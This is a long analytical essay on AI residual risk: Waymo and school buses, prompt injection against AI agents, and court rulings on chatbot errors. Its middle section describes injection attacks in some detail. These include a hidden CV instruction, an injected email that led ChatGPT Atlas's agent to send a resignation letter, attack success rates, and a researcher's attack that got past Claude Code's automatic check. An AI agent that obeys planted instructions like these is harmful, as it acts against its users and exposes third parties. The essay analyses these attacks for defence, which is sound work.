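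The argument strongly supports running the service, but it does not show that the cars should drive everywhere at all hours. Austin's schools asked for a pause only at pick-up and drop-off times. Suppose Waymo drives 300,000 miles a week in Austin, a fifth of them at those times. A ten-week pause would shift 600,000 miles to human drivers. Based on Waymo's figures for the city, they would have about 1.6 more crashes with an injury and about 0.1 more with a serious injury. If the pause prevented a dozen illegal passes of stopped school buses, it would prevent more serious injuries than it caused as long as more than one pass in 120 would have seriously injured a child. Nobody knows whether the true risk is above or below that, so Waymo's excellent overall record cannot show whether the pause would be safer. Some human drivers would also pass the buses illegally, which would reduce the benefit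 of a pause.

### Harm to different people

Most of the people hurt by driverless cars will not be people whom human drivers would have hurt. If driverless cars injure seven pedestrians where human drivers would have injured 93, that is much better overall, but some of the seven might have been unharmed with human drivers on the road. Those people could object that the company made others safer by putting them in danger.

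The philosopher Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that a risky policy should be justified to each person by their prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. On this view, a pedestrian whose chance of injury falls has good reason to accept driverless cars, even if one later injures her. Other philosophers give more weight to the complaints of those who are actually harmed. But if humans kept driving instead, the people they injured would have equally serious complaints.

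Frick's reply works only if the risk falls for everyone, and average risk can fall while the risk to one group rises. Waymo's figures show large reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but they have no separate category for children at school buses. These children probably still gain overall. Suppose a child's yearly chance of being injured by a car is 10 in 100,000, and crossing to the bus accounts for 1 of those 10. If driverless cars cut the other 9 to 2 but double the risk at the bus to 2, her total falls to 4, though she could fairly ask why Waymo doesn't remove the risk at the bus as well.

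### Risk without consent

Pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose to be exposed to the risks of a Waymo car. Human drivers don't ask pedestrians for consent either, and requiring it would end all traffic. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage.

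Ordinary traffic meets this condition fairly well, because most adults both impose risks on the road and bear them. Waymo's cars impose a risk on a seven-year-old at a bus stop, but she imposes none on Waymo, and the company collects the fares. She still benefits if its cars replace more dangerous drivers, so driverless taxis can meet the requirement that the arrangement be to her advantage.

It is harder to show that the risk was fair to the children. Waymo could not have asked every child in Austin for consent, but the school district spoke for them and made a limited request. By refusing it, Waymo decided how much risk the children should bear. Waymo broke no order, because the district was not its regulator and NHTSA asked about a pause without ordering one. But a company that relies on public benefit to justify a risk without consent has a strong reason to defer to the body that represents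 the people at risk, at least when deferring is only a small burden.

### A fault the company knows about

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. If the car was driving carefully enough for a street full of children, any good driver could have had the same accident. Driving past a school bus with its stop arm out is harder to excuse, especially once the company knows its cars do this.

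T. M. Scanlon allows for this distinction in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that people may carry on activities that will predictably injure someone, as long as they take reasonable precautions. Once a company knows of a particular fault, what counts as a reasonable precaution changes, because the company can now act against that fault.

Defenders of Waymo can reply that human failures are just as predictable. Cities know that some drivers will pass school buses, and five did so beside the Waymo car in January. Every complex system has known faults, so banning cars with known faults would keep even the safest ones off the road. Injuries might also rise overall if a child's injury counted as worse because a company had foreseen it.

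Knowing about a fault does not always oblige a company to stop operating. But Waymo has much more control over its cars than a city has over its drivers. It updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, and it can keep them away from a place or situation even sooner. Human drivers are therefore too low a standard for a known fault, and Waymo should be judged by what it could have done at a reasonable cost.

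Waymo has shown that partial restrictions are practical by limiting driving in bad weather while it worked on the flood problem and limiting freeway driving while it worked on construction zones. It refused a comparable restriction for school buses because it believed the fix was sufficient. That belief was reasonable only if Waymo had good evidence for it, but the district had already reported five illegal passes after an earlier assurance.

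Before deciding on the recall in December 2025, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall filing gives no figures. Parents in Austin could judge whether the company was right to refuse if Waymo published the human rate and the share of encounters in which its own cars passed a stopped bus, before and after the fix.

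## AI assistants that obey instructions hidden in what they read

Strangers can deliberately make an AI assistant fail, whereas the rare situations that confuse driverless cars mostly arise by chance. An assistant that reads a web page or email for its user may follow instructions that somebody planted there, as if the user had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is most dangerous with AI agents, which can send messages, spend money or delete files from the user's accounts.

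David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The recruiter never sees the sentence, and an honest candidate may miss out on an interview.

### A resignation letter the user never asked for

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. The agent can view pages, click and type as the user would. That December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) disclosed a flaw in the agent. In a demonstration, an attacker sent the user a malicious email. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took its contents as instructions, and sent a letter of resignation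 to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI found the flaw itself, using a language model it had trained to attack the agent, so nobody lost a job. It then trained the agent to resist attacks of this kind and gave the new version to all Atlas users. According to OpenAI, a hijacked agent might also forward private emails, send money or delete files.

Other products had similar flaws. Brave, which makes a rival browser, disclosed one in Perplexity's Comet browser, according to Fortune (2025). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that could leak data without any action by the user.

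### Why a model confuses text with orders

When an assistant opens a web page, the model receives the page's text in the same stream as the company's instructions and the user's request. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that nothing inside the model separates instructions from data. Developers can label the web page as data or train the model to prioritize the user's request. Both methods help, but the label is just more text that the model processes along with the rest.

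SQL injection, an older problem with databases, looks similar. Someone types a command into a box on a website, and the database behind the site runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending their own command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Websites were also slow to adopt the fix. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many sites had come to depend on unprotected databases. David C fears that companies are now adding language models to their products in the same way.

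Attackers also look for ways around each new defence, whereas school buses don't change when Waymo fixes how its cars treat them. A filter that blocks known phrases fails because attackers can reword an order in endless ways. OpenAI's automated attacker adapts too. It tries an attack on a simulated agent, then uses the agent's reasoning to revise the attack. OpenAI has an advantage because outsiders cannot see that reasoning, but it still has to find every serious flaw before an attacker finds one.

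### What the NCSC and OpenAI expect

David C wrote on 8 December 2025 that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. He called it a residual risk that no product can remove, and advised against using language models in systems that cannot tolerate that risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams.

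Neither statement has been proved mathematically. David C's argument concerns how current language models work, so it might not apply to a different kind of model, just as the limits of trigram models didn't apply to later models. OpenAI's comparison makes the remaining risk sound familiar, since people keep using email despite scams. But a scam has to fool each person separately, whereas a text that hijacks one copy of an assistant will probably hijack many others.

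OpenAI's actions since then fit its forecast. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company added a mode with extra protection for the small number of users who might need it. In September it introduced always-on agents called "dots", and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before they act. The large improvements of 2026, which came after the NCSC post, make attacks succeed less often, but they don't give the model the boundary that David C says it lacks.

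### How often attacks succeed

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The table gives results for four Anthropic models released between late 2025 and mid-2026. The results come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and two in VentureBeat.

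| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Programming, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
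| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test | 15 | 2.0% |

On the general test, run by the security firm Gray Swan, the attacks' success rate fell by nearly two thirds from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios, which is the strongest evidence that better models alone might nearly solve the problem. However, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in programming also failed every time, yet VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts on the later Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in programming before safeguards were applied. Either the newer model was more vulnerable or the attacks were stronger.

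According to an October 2026 figure from Cross, 2.87% of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Direct attacks succeeded only about 0.01% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models in November, so the latest products may do better.

A low rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reported a 1% success rate in an earlier test against an attacker who adapted, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a meaningful risk. By the formula for repeated tries, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

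1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. If they were, a 4.7% success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 would have meant a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Some attacks probably fail however often someone repeats them. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than independent attempts would.

Most pages and emails contain no attack, so the risk to one user can still be small. Suppose an assistant reads 100 pages or emails a day, one in 100,000 contains an attack, and 2% of attacks succeed. The user would have about a 0.7% chance of having their assistant hijacked in a year. Among 100 million such users, that would mean about 730,000 hijackings a year. These numbers are invented, and the share of pages with attacks would probably rise if attacks became profitable.

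### A test score of zero

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code, its programming agent, in a mode that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

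Both results can be correct. No successes in 720 independent runs gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.4%, by the same reasoning as for driverless miles without a death. But that limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and Rehberger designed a different one. An intelligent attacker causes distribution shift deliberately, by looking for whatever the test left out.

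PromptArmor also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including a version of Gemini 4, in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long business tasks. The company works in AI security and has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but the successful attacks are still evidence that these models are vulnerable.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

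The best argument against pessimism is that a product can be safe even if its language model is easy to fool. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, proposed a design called CaMeL that divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find her plumber's latest invoice and forward it to her accountant.

1. The first model sees the request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: find the invoice, look up the accountant's address in the contacts, and send the invoice there.
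2. The second model reads the emails and picks out the invoice. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and applies security rules before every action.

If one of the emails contains an order to send her tax documents to a stranger, the second model may treat it as a genuine request, but the program has no step for sending them. If the attack instead changes the address for the invoice, a rule can block the message because the address came from an untrusted email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that untrusted text cannot influence which actions the agent takes or their order. Even 100 attempts to add a step would therefore fail, provided the software and its rules contain no mistakes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo,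 a set of test tasks for agents.

CaMeL does not guarantee that what the assistant reads is true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks that redirect an agent to a different task from attacks that feed it false content while it does its assigned task. The second model could still pick out a fake invoice, and the accountant might pay it.

The design also makes an assistant somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning. Part of it will be hard to remove, though. If a user says "do whatever my landlord's email asks", the first model cannot plan the steps without reading the email. The user wants the assistant to obey text written by somebody else, which is what the design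 prevents.

David C recommends a simpler rule, from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have only the powers that person would have. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more in the user's accounts than the stranger could. This rule runs into the same difficulty. According to The Record, its author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

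OpenAI uses a narrower safeguard designed for cases where an attack succeeds. Blockchain News reports that if an attack causes ChatGPT to try to send conversation data to a third party, separate software detects the attempt and shows the user what would be sent. ChatGPT sends the data only if the user confirms.

Nobody has yet built a language model that always resists prompt injection. A company could therefore prevent hijackings only in the product, by building an assistant that never acts on instructions in a stranger's text, but that assistant would do fewer jobs. A company that gives its assistant wider powers has accepted some hijackings in exchange for usefulness.

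### Asking users to supervise

OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out of sites the agent doesn't need, to give it specific tasks, and to review its confirmation requests carefully. The agent should ask before consequential actions such as buying something or sending an email. These requests can work when the user understands the action. Someone who asked for an out-of-office reply would probably notice a resignation letter if she read it before approving.

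Other actions are much harder to judge. A person who asks an agent to fix her computer may have to approve a command she does not understand. A person who asks for a summary of 40 emails would have to read them herself to check whether one of them misled the agent. Aarons, by contrast, had the trial transcript and the training to compare it with ChatGPT's summary.

Frequent approval requests make this worse. An agent that asks for approval 40 times a working day makes about 10,000 requests a year. If one of those results from an attack, a user who approves everything without looking will still be right 99.99% of the time. Checking each request for ten seconds would take about 28 hours a year. Automation bias also makes users more likely to approve.

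An agent that asks for approval less often can therefore protect people better. Suppose a user is asked to approve every action and reads only 10% of the requests properly. She will catch about 10% of the harmful ones, even if she recognises every harmful request she reads. If the agent asks only about payments and messages to new people, she might read 90% of the requests. If those categories include 80% of harmful actions, she will catch about 72% of all harmful actions. The 20% outside those categories would go ahead without a request, so software would have to check them.

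Heaton reports that in mid-August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default in Claude Code, replacing permission requests. Unlike people, software does not get tired, so the change may well make users safer on average. But Rehberger's attack got past the check, and users who no longer see the requests are less likely to notice that something is wrong.

Relying heavily on users' supervision is also unfair when the product's main attraction is that they can stop paying attention. In 2025 OpenAI warned Atlas users against telling the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. It now offers dots to take "ongoing responsibility" across the apps a user connects, freeing up the user's time and attention. But users can set rules for what dots may do, and a rule set once is easier to get right than thousands of separate approvals. OpenAI also runs a separate check before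 dots act. This puts some of the work on the company, which can test the check against far more attacks than any user will see.

A user also cannot consent on behalf of everyone affected. Her inbox may contain a friend's medical news or a client's contract, and neither the friend nor the client chose her assistant or agreed to its risks. If their information leaks, the attacker is the main wrongdoer. But the assistant's maker and deployer decide how much an attacker can gain, since, as David C points out, a hijacked assistant can do whatever its tools allow.

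An assistant that could read emails and write drafts, but not send them, would have left the resignation letter in a drafts folder. Makers could start every user with these limited powers and let them add others one at a time. That would be a nuisance for most people and a real burden for some, such as a person with a hand injury who relies on the agent to send her messages, though she could turn sending on. Lockdown Mode instead puts the burden on users who need more protection. A journalist may know that she is a target, but someone who receives the same malicious email as a million other people has no reason to turn it on.

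## Who answers for an error the company warned about

When an AI system misleads someone, the company behind it can often point to a notice that the system makes mistakes. Courts have so far disagreed about how far such a notice excuses the company.

### A refund that Air Canada did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid about C$1,640 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and soon applied for a partial refund. Air Canada refused because it does not give the discount after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

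In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page, but it did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

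The case is weak evidence of how courts will treat errors that a company cannot remove. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been repeating text that an employee wrote. An airline representative admitted the chatbot's words were misleading and told Moffatt the company would update the chatbot. Rivers mentions no warning that the chatbot might be wrong.

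### The warnings in Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation, an accusation ChatGPT had invented. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

The court gave three reasons, quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. A notice below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and Riehl knew from experience that it made things up. Within an hour and a half, he had established that the summary was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

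The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The court replied that this argument would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault, because OpenAI would have to answer for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took". The court also accepted an expert's evidence that OpenAI led the industry in avoiding such errors. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so the company will probably always meet it.

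The third reason was that Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage. The ABA Journal reports that he also had not asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which ruled out punitive damages.

Any one of these reasons would have been enough, so the case does not show that a warning defeats a defamation claim by itself. The warning helped OpenAI only because of its effect on one well-informed reader. If an employer had believed the accusation and dropped Walters, the first and third reasons would have been much weaker. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects disclaimers to become less persuasive as people trust AI more.

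### German rulings in 2026

German courts have since been less receptive to the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. In one case, a chatbot on a cosmetic treatment practice's website told a visitor that the two doctors who ran it, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had completed specialist training. The practice argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the developer had trained it only on accurate text from the website. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the practice responsible. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares this result to the Air Canada decision. According to MME (2026), the operator is liable for false statements even if the chatbot learned only from accurate data.

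After the first complaint, the practice had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist", and the false answers stopped. The judges treated this as proof that the practice controlled what its chatbot told people. Nobody could have made the chatbot right about everything, but the practice could stop it from making this claim. The judges allowed an appeal.

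In the second case, Google's AI Overviews falsely described two Munich publishers as known for scams and subscription traps. The software had mixed them up with other companies, and none of the linked pages connected them. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction against Google. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements and that the publishers could have them stopped without proving fault. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

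Google argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that whoever makes a statement isn't excused because others can disprove it. German law already holds newspapers liable for a false front-page headline, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. They also found that nothing in the overview itself suggested it might be unreliable, so the ruling doesn't settle how much a prominent warning would have helped.

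Google told the court that the offending text no longer appeared. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reports that the court considered this insufficient because the software could produce similar text again. Google therefore has to stop a system whose output it cannot fully predict from repeating the error. It could stop showing overviews for searches about these publishers, though that would also remove correct ones. A repetition would not automatically lead to a fine, because German courts fine a company for breaching such an injunction only if it was at fault. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google planned to appeal.

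Four days later a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about overviews that named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. Those overviews stayed close to the linked search results. SKW Schwarz concludes that the further an answer departs from its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the company's own. By that test, hallucinations are the riskiest output for a company, since no other website made the claim.

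US courts have yet to decide liability in many of the newer cases, including the Raine, Winters and Wan lawsuits. In another lawsuit, a business owner blames ChatGPT for faulty legal guidance. Schrager's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* lists the likely questions: whether the product was defective or the owner misused it, how a fix would affect it, and whether a blanket warning that AI makes mistakes is enough.

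### What a warning can do

A warning lets adults decide for themselves what to use a chatbot for. Someone who knows that it makes mistakes can ask it for a recipe but phone the court about an eviction. If warnings never reduced companies' responsibility for errors, companies might offer only what is safe for their least careful users. A company that could only lose by admitting a limit would also have reason to keep quiet about it. AEI argues that the Walters decision encourages companies to be open about their products' problems.

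A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't identify which answers are wrong. If one answer in 100 is false, the same notice appears beside the 99 true ones. The notice makes users safer only if they check the answers, and checking all 100 takes up much of the time the chatbot saved.

Experiments suggest that warnings change people's behaviour but don't necessarily improve their judgment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in pictures, then showed them a language model's advice and let them answer again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, and others got one of two other measures against overreliance. The measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at deciding when to rely on the model.

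A warning attached to a particular answer can do more. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. Such warnings help most if the system is less sure when it is wrong. In the psychiatric triage test, however, the chatbots reported high confidence in their answers every time they missed an emergency.

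Companies also tell customers things that make their warnings easier to ignore. In its terms, OpenAI tells users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth, yet it also sells agents that take over work so that users can turn their attention elsewhere. In the Munich case, Google argued that users know AI answers need checking. After losing, it told reporters that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate. Both claims can be true, but the second gives people a reason not to check.

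A warning shown to users does not reach the people an answer is about. Walters could be accused of a crime in a ChatGPT answer without ever using ChatGPT, and the Munich publishers did not agree to anything by appearing in a search. A warning most clearly justifies shifting responsibility to the user when the user has the skill, the time and a duty to check the answer, as courts have held when sanctioning lawyers for invented citations.

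### The lawsuits by US states

States have challenged both what OpenAI tells the public and what ChatGPT answers. According to George Mason University (2026), Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026, and Florida's attorney general called it the first such lawsuit led by a state. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits under their consumer protection laws.

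In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while appearing compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states still have to prove these allegations.

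OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures help in judging how much good the product does, but readers can learn little from an average about the few teenagers who have the longest conversations. OpenAI also wants states to regulate the whole industry instead of one company. That is reasonable, because other chatbots share many of these limits.

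California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the lawsuit calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large, but that claim is also unproven.

These lawsuits could reduce the legal protection that disclaimers give companies. In a consumer protection case, a court can consider the overall impression a company gave its customers. A truthful notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes would therefore be a weak defence if the states could show that OpenAI's other statements led people to think the chatbot was safe for uses where those mistakes are dangerous.

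### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the US must also warn investors about important risks, and those warnings can show what a company knew before somebody got hurt. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after. They used language models to sort the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples.

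In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include false information, unreliable performance and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The share of system failures without any disclosure fell from 61% in 2016–2019 to 19% in 2024–2026.

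Large AI companies have increasingly told investors that their systems can fail. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% for Alphabet and 41% for Meta. A company that disclosed the risk can hardly claim that the failure was unimaginable. But the warnings are often as vague as the notices users see, and almost half of the valid matches between incidents and earlier warnings rest on a general sentence about the company's AI. These warnings don't show that the company knew its error rate on a particular task, which matters much more when judging whether it should have released the product for that task.

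For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, the matching warning in the company's filings named only the company as the one harmed. Of the 845 incidents whose risk type companies had disclosed both before and after, companies left the warning unchanged after 45% and made only changes unrelated to that risk after another 44%. Companies reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents.

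Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond investor filings to annual reports, AI policies and other public documents. Their sample contained the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Of the 100 largest, 32% did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% did not, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

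A company may know about a risk and manage it without publishing anything about it, and one wrong answer is too small to matter to investors in a company of Alphabet's size. Both studies leave out unlisted companies, including OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Still, deployers seem to disclose less than makers. Companies that supplied the system had disclosed the risk before 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed someone else's. Air Canada and the doctors' practice were both deployers, so those who answer to the public for a chatbot may be the least prepared for its errors.

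### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make it easier to claim compensation for some of these errors. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker must pay for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was not at fault, and it cannot use its terms of service to avoid this liability.

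The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation. Someone hit by a driverless car could therefore claim under it, but Moffatt, Walters and the Munich publishers could not.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, how the maker presents it and whether it keeps learning after its release. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that AI makes mistakes may affect what people expect, but it isn't a complete defence.

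The person harmed normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be nearly impossible with a language model whose own developers cannot explain a particular answer, so the directive eases the burden in several ways:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence such as test results. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect.
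- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The maker can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude this defence. The defence could help with a new kind of failure, but not with hallucination or prompt injection, which companies describe in their own documents. A maker therefore weakens this defence by admitting that a limit is well known.

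In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applying the previous directive held the blood authority liable for a known defect that nobody could remove. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection but for years had no test to find it. The judge reasoned that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, that nobody had told patients otherwise, and that the defence for undiscoverable defects did not cover a known risk. Later English judges have been more willing to consider whether a risk was avoidable and what benefits the product brings.

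A court that followed the 2001 ruling could hold a maker liable for an error that no company knows how to prevent. But an error isn't automatically a defect. Hardly anyone expects a chatbot to be right about everything, so a court would have to decide what error rate people are entitled to expect, and perhaps set different rates for film trivia and drug doses.

Chatbots raise another difficulty because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that the same reasoning covers bad medical advice from a chatbot. The injured user could reply that the software itself was defective,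 for example because it failed to ask an obvious question. The user's argument seems stronger the more the fault lies in how the software works, but courts have yet to decide.

### The AI Act's accuracy duties

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent errors instead of compensating people for them. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate, perform consistently throughout their use, and be as resilient as possible to faults and to inconsistencies in their surroundings. Makers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. They must also remove or reduce risks as far as technically feasible and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The act therefore permits errors that nobody can remove, provided the maker measures them and justifies accepting them.

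High-risk uses include face recognition by police, software that ranks job applicants, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot usually falls outside the category. The act also gives an injured person little direct help. The Munich court noted that the act lets that person complain to the authorities, in addition to any remedies under other laws.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses the act lists, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies time to prepare, but until the duties apply, an injured person cannot rely on a breach of them to make a court presume a defect under the new directive.

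### Who should pay for residual risk

Under fault-based liability, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the people harmed bear the cost of the remaining errors. Under strict liability, the company bears that cost too. Economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) shows that both rules can give a company reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost. Only strict liability also gives the company reason to consider offering the product less widely.

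A chatbot might earn its maker 10 cents per answer from advertising and, after all reasonable precautions, do an average of 50 cents of harm. If each answer is worth only 20 cents to the user, the chatbot does more harm than good. Fault-based liability would leave it on the market, while strict liability would make it unprofitable.

If each answer is worth $2, the chatbot does far more good than harm, but strict liability would still cost its maker 40 cents more per answer than it earns. The maker could charge for answers, and most users would still be better off. But some could not pay, and others might not realise how much the answers are worth. If the maker withdrew the chatbot, people would lose a service worth several times the harm it does.

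Techdirt worries that chatbot companies might leave Germany because of the Munich ruling. Google could remove AI Overviews there, but a chatbot company has nothing else to offer. The security expert Bruce Schneier suggests that liability could make many uses of AI agents unprofitable. The judge in the Walters case was also concerned that a developer could not operate a language model without facing liability for its mistakes.

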